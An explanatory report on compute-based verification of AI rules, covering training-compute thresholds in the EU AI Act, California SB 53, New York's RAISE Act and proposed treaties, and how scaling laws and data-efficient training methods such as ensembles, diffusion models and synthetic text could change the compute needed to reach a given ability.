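# How gains in sample efficiency would weaken compute-based verification of AI development

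## What compute-based verification is and what it assumes

Compute-based verification means checking that companies or countries follow a rule on artificial intelligence by monitoring chips, data centres and the work that runs on them. "Compute" refers both to the machines that do the calculation and to the amount they do. The approach exists because training a leading AI model takes so much calculation that the machines fill large buildings and draw as much power as a town, which makes them hard to hide. Several laws and draft treaties therefore base their obligations on the amount of calculation used in training. If future models could learn as much from far less data, as children seem to, that amount might fall and the checks would become less effective. How much less effective is uncertain, because a model that needs less data does not necessarily need less calculation.

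Verification became a practical concern in the autumn of 2026. The Atlantic Council's *What the proposed AI slowdown means for the US, China, and humanity* (2026) assessed new commitments from the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies, and Axios reported in September that the United States and China had agreed to hold a dialogue on advanced AI. A promise between rivals to slow down is worth little to either if neither can tell whether the other is keeping it.

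### Counting the calculation

A language model is a very long list of numbers, called parameters, and a fixed recipe for combining them with an input. The model processes text as tokens, which are pieces about the length of a short word. During training, the model predicts the next token, and a program measures the error and adjusts every parameter slightly to reduce it. Each arithmetic operation in this process, such as an addition or a multiplication, is a FLOP (floating-point operation). A model's training compute is the total number of FLOPs used to train it.

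Engineers estimate that total with a short formula:

C = 6 × N × D

Here C is training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens the model processes. The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter per token. Making a prediction takes two, because the computer multiplies each parameter by some value and adds the result to a running sum. Working out how much each parameter contributed to the error takes about four more. The formula leaves out some smaller computations, and for models that use only some of their parameters on each token, N should include only those active parameters.

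Training a hypothetical model with 100 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens of text would take 6 × 10^11 × 2 × 10^13, or 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) calculates that one Nvidia A100 chip, at its rated speed of 312 trillion operations per second, performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week. Training the example model in a week would therefore take about 63,000 A100s running at full speed. Real training runs reach perhaps 40 per cent of the rated speed. The newer Nvidia H100, now the usual unit for counting AI capacity, is rated at roughly 10^15 operations per second, so 10,000 H100s running at 40 per cent of that speed would need about five weeks.

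FLOP, a total number of operations, is easily confused with FLOP per second (FLOP/s), the rate at which chips perform them. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, a law journal article, compares the total to the distance a car has travelled; FLOP/s would then be its speed. Some rules limit the total and others limit the rate, since a slow cluster of chips can reach the same total if it runs for longer.

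Experts and legislators differ somewhat on which stages of training to count. Pre-training is the long first run on a broad body of text. Post-training follows and includes fine-tuning on selected examples and reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and a score rewards success. Heim and Koessler recommended counting only pre-training, partly because fine-tuning usually took around 1 per cent as much compute, although they also cite estimates that post-training can improve a model as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would. Legislators in the EU, California and New York chose to count both. That looks like the safer choice now, since developers put far more compute into reinforcement learning than they did in 2024.

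### Why chips became the thing to check

An inspector of AI development could in principle examine the algorithms, the data, the finished model or the chips. Algorithms and data are easy to copy and hide. Finished models are opaque even to their developers, and the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* judges current techniques for interpreting them inadequate for reliably proving anything to another party. Chips, by contrast, are physical objects that an authority can count, trace and withhold.

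The chips also need a great deal of electricity. A facility with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts around the clock and has to get rid of the same amount of heat, according to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a study of how states might enforce AI treaties. Very few firms can make the chips. Taiwan's TSMC produces about 90 per cent of the most advanced AI chips, according to the UN board. Koopmanschap and Barten add that only ASML builds the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits, and only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron produce the high-bandwidth memory that sits beside the processor. With so few factories to watch, following each new chip from production to its data centre is at least feasible.

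Heim and Koessler add that a developer can estimate training compute before a run begins, whereas a test of dangerous abilities needs a model to test. A cloud company can also confirm how much compute a customer used without learning the customer's secrets. And because compute costs money, a rule that applies only above a high compute threshold mostly spares universities and small firms.

### Where the lines are

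The first government threshold appeared in October 2023, when President Biden's Executive Order 14110 required companies to notify the US government of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. President Trump revoked the order when he returned to office. The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. Its provider must then notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a regularly updated timeline, reports that legislators amended the Act in 2026 and that it takes full effect in 2028. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission has already been able, since 2 August 2026, to evaluate these models, restrict their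 access to the market and fine providers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million.

In the United States, the states have taken over regulating frontier AI. California's law, reproduced in the legislation archive AGORA as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier model as a broadly trained, general-purpose model whose training took more than 10^26 operations, including any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The 2026 version of the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses the same definition. Both laws put their heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. California's took effect in January 2026, and a similar law in Illinois starts in 2027, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). New York's governor signed the present text on 27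 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Large developers must register by then, and the state's attorney general has already set up a unit to enforce the law, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

FRB Law's *New York's RAISE Act Is Now Law* describes the 2025 version of the act, which also covered certain models made by distillation, or training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Distillation can reproduce much of a large model's ability with a small fraction of its compute. The redrafted definition now in force no longer has a clause on distillation.

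Treaty proposals go further and would forbid training above a compute threshold. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for international agreements or for ways to verify them, and found that four include a specific figure for the threshold. The four, all from 2025, are *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* by Aaron Scher and colleagues, *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* by Ananthi Al Ramiah and colleagues, *A Narrow Path* by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, and *Keep the Future Human* by Anthony Aguirre.

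| Rule or proposal | Total training compute | Other lines | Effect | Status, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP (2024 text) | None | Notification, evaluation, risk reduction, incident reports | Commission can enforce since August 2026 |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 operations | $500 million revenue for the heavier duties | Published safety framework, transparency and incident reports | In force since January 2026 |
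| New York RAISE Act | 10^26 operations | $500 million revenue for the heavier duties | As in California, plus registration | In force from 1 January 2027 |
| Scher and colleagues | Cap at 10^24 FLOP; monitoring from 10^22 | Post-training cap at 10^23 FLOP; monitoring of clusters from 16 H100s | Prohibition above the caps | Proposal |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | Cap at 10^25 FLOP | None | Prohibition above the cap | Proposal |
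| Miotti and colleagues | Cap at 10^27 FLOP; licence from 10^25 | Cluster cap at 10^19 FLOP/s; licence from 10^17 | Prohibition above the caps | Proposal |
| Aguirre | Cap at 10^27 FLOP; licence from 10^25 | Cluster cap at 10^20 FLOP/s; licence from 10^18 | Prohibition above the caps | Proposal |

The strict caps differ by a factor of a thousand. The hypothetical model from earlier, at 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, would be illegal under Scher's treaty and Al Ramiah's. Miotti and Aguirre would allow it with a licence, the EU would require notification, and the California and New York rules would not apply. Scher's figure of 16 H100s is only enough chips to fill two ordinary AI servers. At 40 per cent of rated speed, they would need about 18 days to reach the monitoring line of 10^22 FLOP and about five years to reach the cap. This wide margin gives the treaty some protection if the compute needed to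 train a dangerous model falls, but it also means monitoring a very large number of small machines.

### Reporting rules and treaty caps

The laws in the table are reporting rules, at least for compute. Each requires a company that the authorities already know or can easily find to declare what it has trained, so nobody has to search for a data centre. New York requires the developer's name, addresses, major owners and three contact persons. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, describes California's design as trusting companies to manage their risks and disclose the evidence, while giving public bodies the means to test the companies' claims.

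The second half of that design is still underdeveloped, and for now developers calculate their own compute totals. In *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, Moses (2026) points out that no California law requires AI companies to be audited, though an executive order of September 2026 told state agencies to draft recommendations on mandatory independent verification. SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to review the definition of a frontier model every year, starting by 1 January 2027, and to consider whether outsiders can verify which developers fall under it.

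A treaty cap is harder to verify than a reporting rule because it forbids certain training runs, and whoever starts one will not declare it. Koopmanschap and Barten divide the task into keeping monitored data centres from doing forbidden work, steering every newly made chip into a monitored data centre, and finding the chips that are already hidden. A reporting rule does not need most of this. The UN board describes an arrangement between the two, in which developers would notify an authority before a large run and cloud providers would check for that notice before granting access to their machines. That would stop a customer who tried to rent capacity in secret, but it would do little about an organisation that owns its chips.

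Falling compute needs therefore weaken the two kinds of rule in different ways. Suppose better methods cut the compute needed for some level of ability by a factor of ten. A model that used to take 2 × 10^26 operations now takes 2 × 10^25, so it no longer meets the California and New York definitions, and its developer can lawfully disclose nothing about it. The state can repair much of this loss, because it still knows who the large developers are and the legislature can lower the threshold or choose a different test. Whether a compute threshold is worth keeping is disputed. The richest developers will probably spend their savings on stronger models and stay above the threshold, so those that drop below it will mostly be some way behind the frontier. California's legislators anticipated this, acknowledging in the opening findings of SB 53 that models from smaller companies, or from behind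 the frontier, may one day pose catastrophic risks and require further legislation.

Under a cap, the same tenfold saving lets a country reach the ability the cap was meant to prevent without breaking the treaty. The parties can lower the cap to a tenth of its level, if they can agree to, but inspectors then have to find violations a tenth of the size. A violation that once required 10,000 H100s for five weeks would now require 1,000 for the same time. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden chips to be the first part of the system to fail as facilities shrink.

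### The assumption at risk

Every line in the table rests on the assumption that dangerous abilities need a lot of compute. The best evidence for this is the steady relation between compute and performance described by scaling laws, which are fitted formulas that predict a model's error from its size and amount of training data. Heim and Koessler use this relation to argue that compute is hard to circumvent, because a developer who trains with less of it will generally end up with a weaker model. Their argument holds only for a given architecture and training algorithm. Scaling laws describe how performance improves with compute under today's methods, so they do not rule out a different method that reaches the same result with much less.

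Heim and Koessler accept that better algorithms lower the compute needed for a given ability, and they expect the change to be gradual. If it is, legislators and treaty parties can revise a compute threshold every year or two, and California has put such a review into law. A sudden drop would be much harder to handle, because by the time they agreed on a new threshold, many more organisations could have trained a model that the old one was meant to catch. A reporting rule can still work if it misses a few models, since its purpose is to identify those that deserve a closer look, but a single hidden run may be what a ban is meant to prevent.

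A method that learns from much less data does not necessarily need less training compute. Sample efficiency describes how little data a learner needs to reach a given level of performance, while compute efficiency describes how little training compute it needs. Suppose three students prepare for the same exam and get the same mark. Anna reads ten textbooks once each. Ben reads a single textbook twenty times. Carla reads that same book once, using a better way of taking notes that adds no time. Ben and Carla are equally sample-efficient, since each needed a tenth of Anna's material. But Carla spent a tenth of Anna's time, while Ben spent twice as long as Anna.

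In the formula for training compute, D counts every token the model processes, including repeats. A model that goes through a tenth of the text twenty times therefore takes twice as much compute to train as a model of the same size that goes through all of it once. If gains in sample efficiency come from this kind of repetition, training runs will need more chips or more weeks than they do today and will be easier for inspectors to detect.

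## Scaling-law theory: when needing less data means needing less compute

Ben and Carla, the two students who managed with a tenth of the material, represent two ways of using less data: doing more arithmetic on each example, or learning more from it. We can use scaling laws to estimate fairly precisely how each affects training compute.

### The Chinchilla law

The most widely used scaling law takes its name from Chinchilla, a language model that DeepMind built to test it. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters on 5 to 500 billion tokens, and fitted this curve to the results:

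L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts text. It is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next, averaged over many tokens. A loss of 2 corresponds to a probability of about 14 per cent. N is again the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The other five symbols are constants that researchers estimate from training runs.

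E is the error that remains however large the model is, because no model can predict text perfectly. A/N^α is the error from having too small a model, and B/D^β is the error from having too little training data. The exponents α and β determine how fast these errors shrink. With α at 0.35, doubling the model's size reduces A/N^α by about a fifth.

The formula also shows how best to divide a fixed amount of compute between model size and data. Since compute is 6 × N × D, a model that is 1 per cent larger has to train on about 1 per cent less data. The larger size lowers the model term by about α per cent, and the lost data raises the data term by about β per cent. A model is compute-optimal when these changes cancel, so that α × A/N^α equals β × B/D^β. Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, was close to this point. It outperformed DeepMind's earlier Gopher, which had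 used about the same compute on 280 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens.

The original constants contained a mistake. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 245 of the data points from the colours in a published chart and fitted the curve again. Their constants differed, and Hoffmann's team confirmed the reason: its software had averaged the errors when it should have summed them, and so stopped searching too early. The two versions are:

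Original: L = 1.6934 + 406.4/N^0.3392 + 410.7/D^0.2849

Corrected: L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

The original constants imply that a developer with Chinchilla's budget should use about 70 tokens per parameter, but Chinchilla used 20, and Hoffmann's other two methods supported that choice. The corrected constants give about 20.

### Replacing data with a larger model

Under the corrected formula, the optimal model for Chinchilla's budget of 5.88 × 10^23 FLOP has 73 billion parameters and is trained on 1.34 trillion tokens. Its predicted loss is 1.9739, the sum of the floor (1.8172), the model term (0.0803) and the data term (0.0764).

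If only a quarter of the text is available, the data term grows by a factor of 4^0.3658, or 1.66, to 0.1268. To keep the loss the same, the model term has to fall by a factor of 2.69, to 0.0299. This term shrinks slowly as the model grows, so the model needs 2.69^(1/0.3478), or about 17, times as many parameters, for a total of 1.25 trillion. It processes a quarter of the tokens at 17 times the compute per token, so training takes 4.3 times as much compute. With the original constants, the same cut in data requires 12.6 times the parameters and 3.2 times the compute.

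| Data cut by a factor of | Parameters (original fit) | Compute (original fit) | Parameters (corrected fit) | Compute (corrected fit) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | × 2.4 | × 1.2 | × 2.5 | × 1.3 |
| 4 | × 12.6 | × 3.2 | × 17 | × 4.3 |
| 6 | × 104 | × 17 | × 448 | × 75 |

The required compute climbs so steeply because the model term cannot fall below zero. An infinitely large model would reduce that term from 0.0803 to zero, which would let the data term roughly double at the same loss. Data could then be cut by a factor of at most 7.1. The general formula for this limit is (1 + β/α)^(1/β), which is 8.5 with the original constants. *The data black hole at the center of AI*, an essay on sample efficiency, rounds the limit to about ten and uses it to argue that humans learn on a different curve.

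The limit depends on the fit. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues, 2023) used 0.353 for both exponents, which again gives 7.1. *Skaling* (Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues, 2026) poses a more serious challenge. It found that model size and data do not act independently, contrary to the assumption behind Chinchilla's simple sum. It raises the sum of the two terms to a fitted power, which better predicts the performance of models with lopsided ratios of size to data. The expression for the limit stays the same, but the exponents change and give a limit between 2.6 and 8.6. The plain Chinchilla formula, fitted to one of the same datasets, gives about 14. Seven to ten is therefore a fair summary of the usual fits, but some fits give values outside that range.

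The limit also assumes a compute-optimal starting point, but many real models are far from compute-optimal. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that developers often train a small model on far more text than is compute-optimal because the model will be cheap to run afterwards. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) reports that current practice reaches up to 2,000 tokens per parameter.

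For such models, increasing the size can reduce both the data and the compute needed for training. Training an 8-billion-parameter model on 16 trillion tokens takes 7.7 × 10^23 FLOP. According to the corrected formula, a 34-billion-parameter model trained on 0.65 trillion tokens would reach the same loss with about a sixth of the compute. A company that expects billions of queries has good reason to prefer the smaller model, which takes less compute to run. A government training one model in secret might choose the larger one, so a hidden run could need less training compute than comparable commercial models used. The factor of six is rough, since 2,000 tokens per parameter is the sort of extreme ratio where Videau and colleagues found the plain formula least reliable.

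### A learner that gets more from each example

A better learning method works differently. Suppose it makes every token worth k tokens and adds no cost per token. In the formula, D becomes k × D:

L = E + A/N^α + B/(kD)^β

A developer can now keep the model the same size and train it on D/k tokens. The loss stays the same, because each token now counts for k of the old ones, and compute falls by a factor of exactly k. No other model size could reach that loss with less compute. If one could, the old learner could have used that size with k times the tokens and reached the same loss with less than its minimum compute, which is impossible.

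Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, used this idea of "effective data" to study how training methods improved between 2012 and 2023. They also gave parameters an efficiency factor, and the product of the two factors gives the reduction in compute. A method that makes each token and each parameter worth twice as much cuts the compute needed to reach a given loss to a quarter.

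### The ratio r/k

Total training compute equals the number of distinct examples times the compute used on each. If the number of distinct examples falls by a factor of k and the compute per example rises by a factor of r, total compute is multiplied by r/k. This holds for any learning method, whatever its scaling law.

Baron, Berman and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling*, give training compute as C = 6 × U × N × R × M. Here U is the number of distinct tokens, N is the size of the model, R is the number of passes over the tokens (epochs), and M is the number of models in an ensemble, which averages the predictions of separately trained models. Compute per distinct token is then 6 × N × R × M, so r rises with a larger model, more passes or a larger ensemble.

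Some of the added compute is easy to leave out of the count. In *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026) used a 1.7-billion-parameter model to make extra training text by paraphrasing each document up to 16 times. They did not count this paraphrasing as training compute because it can happen outside the training run. A treaty that capped only the compute used in training runs would not cover it either, although inspectors could still find the chips that do it.

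The effect on a threshold is clearest in a compute-optimal run of 2 × 10^25 FLOP, twice the threshold in the EU's AI Act.

Suppose first that a new method needs a tenth of the data (k = 10) but twice as much arithmetic per token (r = 2). The run then needs a fifth of its original compute, or 4 × 10^24 FLOP, which is well below the EU's threshold and also below the 10^25 cap that Al Ramiah and colleagues propose.

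With repetition, r and k are about equal. If a developer trains twice on half the text, r is 2, and k is also 2 if the model learns as much from the second pass as it would from new text. Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, found that a token in the second pass is worth between 0.87 and 1.02 of a new one. At those values, k is between 1.87 and 2.02, and compute is between 7 per cent higher and 1 per cent lower, so the developer needs practically the same number of chips.

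If the developer instead cuts the text by three quarters and compensates with a larger model, k is 4 and r is 17. The run grows to 8.6 × 10^25 FLOP, more than eight times the threshold.

A training run uses less compute only when r is smaller than k, so only that kind of progress can bring a run under a compute threshold. Needing less data may still let in organisations that had chips but lacked text, but the threshold applies to them too. If a method is claimed to be ten times as data-efficient, we therefore can't tell much about its effect on verification until we know how much compute it uses per example.

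Ensembles complicate this somewhat because their members train independently. A developer could spread them over several unconnected sites, each much smaller than one would expect from the total compute. If a rule counts compute per model, regulators would have to define whether an ensemble is one model or many.

### Revisions for repeated data

Chinchilla's formula assumes that every token is new. Muennighoff and colleagues adapted it in 2023 by giving each further pass over the same text a smaller value. In their version, the benefit of repetition levels off but repetition never does harm. Several studies from 2026 found that repeating text does eventually do harm.

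Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, trained hundreds of models of up to 1 billion parameters for as many as 16 passes. They compared the results with what Chinchilla's formula would predict if the repeated tokens were new. The shortfall grew faster than the number of repeats, and it was worse for large models and small collections of text. The cause is overfitting, in which a model memorises its training text and gets worse at predicting anything else. The simplest version of their law adds one penalty, with a fitted constant P:

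L = E + A/N^α + B/(UR)^β + P × (R − 1) × N/U

With a single pass over the data, the penalty is zero and the formula reduces to Chinchilla's. For 500 million distinct tokens and 2 × 10^19 FLOP, the best choice under the old formula is 700 million parameters and 10 passes, while under a fuller version of the new law it is 2.2 billion parameters and 3 passes. Lovelace and colleagues trained both models, and the larger one predicted unseen text better.

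*Practical Scaling Laws* (Bryant and Liu, 2026) likewise separates the examples a model processes from the distinct examples available, and includes a term for overfitting. In its formula, a model too large for its data gets worse even with unlimited compute, so the infinitely large model behind the seven-to-ten limit would be useless. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that the loss from having less data grows with model size, whereas in Chinchilla's formula it is the same for every model.

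These revisions suggest that extra compute may eventually stop making up for missing data. With 500 million distinct tokens, Chai and Xiong predict the lowest loss at 164 million parameters and 5.3 passes over the data. Within the range they studied, compute beyond that point raises the predicted loss, however the developer divides it between parameters and passes.

Baron and colleagues dispute that this is a real ceiling. They say it appeared partly because earlier studies kept settings such as weight decay fixed as the models grew. Weight decay pulls parameters towards zero during training, which discourages memorising. With 100 million distinct tokens, the earlier recipe reached its lowest loss, 3.35, at 10^19 FLOP. Better settings and ensembles lowered the loss to 3.27 with the same compute, and to below 3.20 with ten times as much. The improvement to 3.27 used no additional data or compute,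 so it counts as a gain from better learners, while the further improvement came from using more compute.

Researchers also disagree about when repetition works best. Qin and colleagues found that repeated tokens lose value as the number of distinct tokens per parameter rises. Chai and Xiong found the opposite when they compared repeated runs directly with runs on new text, and they suspect that inferring the value from a fitted curve magnifies small errors. This disagreement matters less for verification, because a repeated token takes as much compute to process as a new one and, apart from small measurement differences, is never worth more. Repetition alone therefore cannot bring r meaningfully below k.

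### Other learning methods and other curves

Each fit is tied to today's methods and, as Bryant and Liu stress, holds for only one kind of data. It also becomes less reliable the further it is extrapolated. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) reports that Chinchilla's predictions get worse as the gap in compute between the fitted runs and the predicted ones widens. The largest runs in Videau and colleagues' own experiments used about 10^22 FLOP, a thousandth of the EU threshold, and the plain formula's prediction of their loss was already off by 5 per cent. That is a large error, given that only 8 per cent of the loss in the Chinchilla example was above the floor.

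The law also predicts error on text, which is an imperfect guide to what a model can do. The law leaves out post-training, so a post-training method could lower the compute needed for some dangerous ability without changing the loss curve.

Diffusion language models, which learn to restore randomly masked text, have scaling exponents similar to those of ordinary models, according to *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025), although they do best with a smaller model and 2.2 to 6.7 times as much data. But Kim and colleagues changed only the training recipe, chiefly by using much stronger weight decay, and measured a parameter exponent of 1.02, against Chinchilla's 0.34. *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields* (2025) compares networks that predict the forces between atoms. As compute grew, networks with the symmetries of physical space built in increased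 their lead over networks that had to learn those symmetries from altered copies of the data.

If a new method changes an exponent, k is no longer a fixed number. Suppose a new learner matches today's at 1 billion tokens but has a data exponent of 0.5 instead of the corrected fit's 0.3658. To match today's learner trained on 100 billion tokens, it would need 3.4 times less data. At 10 trillion tokens, the saving would be almost 12 times. Ho and colleagues tested models of past progress in which the exponents change over time, and these fitted the record nearly as well as the model they chose, so history does not rule out such a shift. A small laboratory experiment could therefore seriously underestimate how much data a new method would save at the frontier, or overestimate it if the exponent moved the other way.

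## Controlled experiments that hold the data fixed

The most direct way to measure a data saving is to fix the amount of text, train on it in different ways, and work out how many times as much text the older method would have needed to do as well. That ratio is k. Few researchers report r, the rise in compute per example, because most of these experiments put no limit on compute, but the model sizes and numbers of passes are usually enough to estimate it.

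### Stronger weight decay and ensembles

Kim and colleagues trained models on 200 million tokens of web text. Their baseline, the "standard recipe", repeats the text and enlarges the model but keeps weight decay at the usual 0.1. It soon overfits. A 1.4-billion-parameter model predicted unseen text worse than a 600-million-parameter one, and the baseline's best loss was 3.75.

The team then searched for the best weight decay, learning rate and number of passes at each model size. The largest models did best with a weight decay of 3.2, about 30 times the usual value. With these settings, every increase in size lowered the loss, and the fitted curve levels off at 3.43 as model size approaches infinity. Without extrapolating to larger models, the 1.4-billion-parameter model did as well as the standard recipe would have with 2.09 times as much text.

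Ensembles lowered the loss further. Each member starts from different random parameters and reads the same text in a different order. Three models of 300 million parameters together reached a lower loss than the 3.43 limit for a single model. A large ensemble does best when its members are trained with twice as many passes and half the weight decay, although these settings would make each member worse on its own. When the team extrapolated both the size and the number of members to infinity, the loss fell to 3.17, and the standard recipe would need 5.17 times as much text to match that. Kim and colleagues describe such limits as rough estimates. For their best real ensemble, five models of 1.4 billion parameters, the figure was 3.75 times as much text.

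One theory is that ensembles help because text contains many useful patterns and each model picks up only some of them. The members have to train separately for this to work. When the team trained ten models jointly, the ensemble beat a single model by only 0.02. The same independence would let a developer spread an ensemble over several sites.

Training five 300-million-parameter models for 16 passes each over 200 million tokens takes 6 × 3×10^8 × 2×10^8 × 16 × 5, or about 3 × 10^19 FLOP. One compute-optimal pass over the same text, with a 10-million-parameter model, takes about 10^16. The ensemble therefore uses a few thousand times as much compute on the same data. This ratio does not compare the two at equal loss, since the ensemble is a far better model.

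The ensemble of five 1.4-billion-parameter models, at 16 passes each, needs about 1.3 × 10^20 FLOP. The standard recipe would reach the same loss with 750 million tokens, which would take 1.1 to 2.2 × 10^19 FLOP if it used a 600-million-parameter model and four to eight passes. So r/k is between 6 and 12, and the ensemble saves text by using roughly ten times the compute. By the same calculation, the single 1.4-billion-parameter model with strong weight decay needs 1.1 to 2.2 times as much compute as the standard recipe. Weight decay adds almost no arithmetic, so most of the extra compute comes from the ensemble.

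An ensemble also takes a lot of compute to run, because every member has to process every query. Kim and colleagues avoided this by distillation. They had an ensemble of eight 300-million-parameter models write new text, then trained one new model of the same size as each member on a mixture of this text and the original. The new model is an eighth of the ensemble's size and kept 83 per cent of the ensemble's gain over the best single model. Its loss was 3.36, compared with 3.32 for the ensemble and 3.57 for the best single model.

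Distillation reduced the compute needed to run the model but increased the compute needed to train it. The student processed 33.4 billion tokens, which took about 6 × 10^19 FLOP, and its eight teachers had already used about 9 × 10^19 FLOP. An inspector who saw only the finished model and its 200 million tokens of text, and assumed a single pass over that text, would estimate 3.6 × 10^17 FLOP, about 1/400 of the actual total.

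### The mathematics result

Kim and colleagues' largest data saving, a factor of 17.5, comes from a different experiment. They took Llama 3.2 3B, a model Meta had already pre-trained, and trained it further on mathematical text. One version made a single pass over 73 billion tokens and averaged 39.2 per cent on three mathematics tests. The team then trained ensembles on about 4 billion of those tokens, with each member making four passes. An ensemble of four averaged 40.4 per cent, and an ensemble of eight averaged 40.6 per cent.

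The eight-member ensemble processed about 128 billion tokens in total, more than the baseline's 73 billion. The four-member ensemble processed about 64 billion and still beat the baseline. For the four-member ensemble, r is 16 (four members times four passes) and k is 17.5, so it used about a tenth less compute than the baseline. Averaging the four models' parameters instead of their predictions gave a single model of ordinary size that scored 41.0.

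This is a rare case of a large data saving that did not require extra compute, but the baseline was weak. Kim and colleagues found that reducing the batch size, the number of text sequences processed before each adjustment of the parameters, from 512 to 64 raised the average score after training on 4 billion tokens from 30.6 to 34.5 per cent, with no extra data or compute. The 73-billion-token run used the larger batch. A better-tuned baseline could easily have erased a saving of a tenth. The count also excludes the pre-training that produced Llama, which a developer starting from nothing would also have to do.

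### Diffusion models and masked text

Diffusion language models, which learn by restoring masked text, seemed for a time to offer a much larger saving. In *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings*, Prabhudesai, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained 100 of them and 100 ordinary models on 25, 50 or 100 million distinct tokens, for up to 800 passes. With 100 million tokens, the ordinary models reached their lowest loss, 3.71, after 50 passes and then overfitted. The diffusion models reached 3.55 after 500 passes and were still improving. According to the fitted curves, repeated text is almost as good as new text for about 100 passes in a diffusion model, compared with four in an ordinary one.

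A diffusion model that makes 100 passes over a hundredth of the text therefore has a k of nearly 100 but also an r of 100. It needs about as much compute as a diffusion model trained once on fresh text, which can be 16 times the compute an ordinary model needs to reach the same loss.

Diffusion overtakes ordinary training only above a certain amount of compute, which grows as the number of distinct tokens raised to the power 2.17. The formula that Prabhudesai and colleagues fitted puts this amount at about 5 × 10^19 FLOP for 100 million tokens and more than 10^30 FLOP for 10 trillion, over ten thousand times the California threshold. An extrapolation that far beyond the data deserves little trust, but it suggests that diffusion helps developers who are very short of text and does little for those who can use most of the web.

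Even the advantage on small datasets may depend heavily on the choice of baseline. Prabhudesai and colleagues attributed it to practice at predicting tokens in many orders, and ordinary models trained on 16 orderings of each passage did nearly as well as diffusion models. *What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?* (2025) instead attributes most of the advantage to randomly removing tokens, and reports that ordinary models can match or beat diffusion models when trained with similar random removal and stronger weight decay.

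In June 2026, Xu and colleagues reran the comparison between diffusion and ordinary models, varying mainly the weight decay. They trained models with 257 million parameters on 100 million tokens. At the usual weight decay, the diffusion model had a loss of 3.60 and the ordinary model 3.88. With strong weight decay, the ordinary model improved to 3.42 and the diffusion model to 3.48, which is roughly a tie because the diffusion figure is an upper bound on its true loss. Much of diffusion's reported advantage therefore came from training the ordinary models with too little weight decay.

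Xu and colleagues then tested whether masking could still help. Their method, masked-input regularisation, trains an ordinary model on each passage twice, once intact and once with random tokens masked. It lowered the loss at all five model sizes they tried, from 72 million to 1.4 billion parameters, and it also worked on computer code. At 1.4 billion parameters the loss fell from 3.347 to 3.317, which they estimate is equivalent to training on about 1.3 times as much text. Processing every passage twice roughly doubles the compute per passage (r is about 2), so reaching a given loss takes roughly 1.5 times the compute. The largest gain on a practical test was ten points on yes-or-no reading questions, but it is less impressive because the model without masking had scored 45 per cent, below the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

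### Synthetic text from the same corpus

A developer can also use a small body of text to produce more text. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic bootstrapped pretraining*, searched a corpus for pairs of related documents, such as a scientific paper and the code that implements it. They trained a model to write the second document of each pair given the first, then ran it over the whole corpus and mixed the results into the training data. The new documents were more than paraphrases. For example, the model turned a forum post about coffee houses in San Diego into an essay on espresso machines and beans.

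They compared three models of 3 billion parameters, each trained on 200 billion tokens in total. The first was trained on 10 billion distinct tokens, repeated 20 times. The second was trained on the same text plus 75 billion synthetic tokens. The third was trained on 200 billion distinct tokens, 20 times as much real text as the first. Adding the synthetic text improved question-answering 42 per cent as much as adding the extra real text did. If accuracy rises with the logarithm of the amount of text, that corresponds to a k of about 20^0.42, or 3.5.

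The final runs used equal compute, but producing the synthetic text took additional compute. Writing 75 billion tokens with a 3-billion-parameter model takes about 4.5 × 10^20 FLOP, an eighth as much as the final run. The model that wrote them also had to be pre-trained and then tuned on the document pairs. If that pre-training was as long as the final run, the whole procedure needs a little over twice the baseline's compute. If a suitable model already exists, the extra compute is closer to an eighth of the baseline's.

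### Reinforcement learning

Robots and game-playing agents learn from real interaction, which is often slow or expensive to collect. Researchers therefore have them learn a world model, which predicts the result of each action, and practise or plan inside it. This replaces real experience with computation even more directly than repeating text does.

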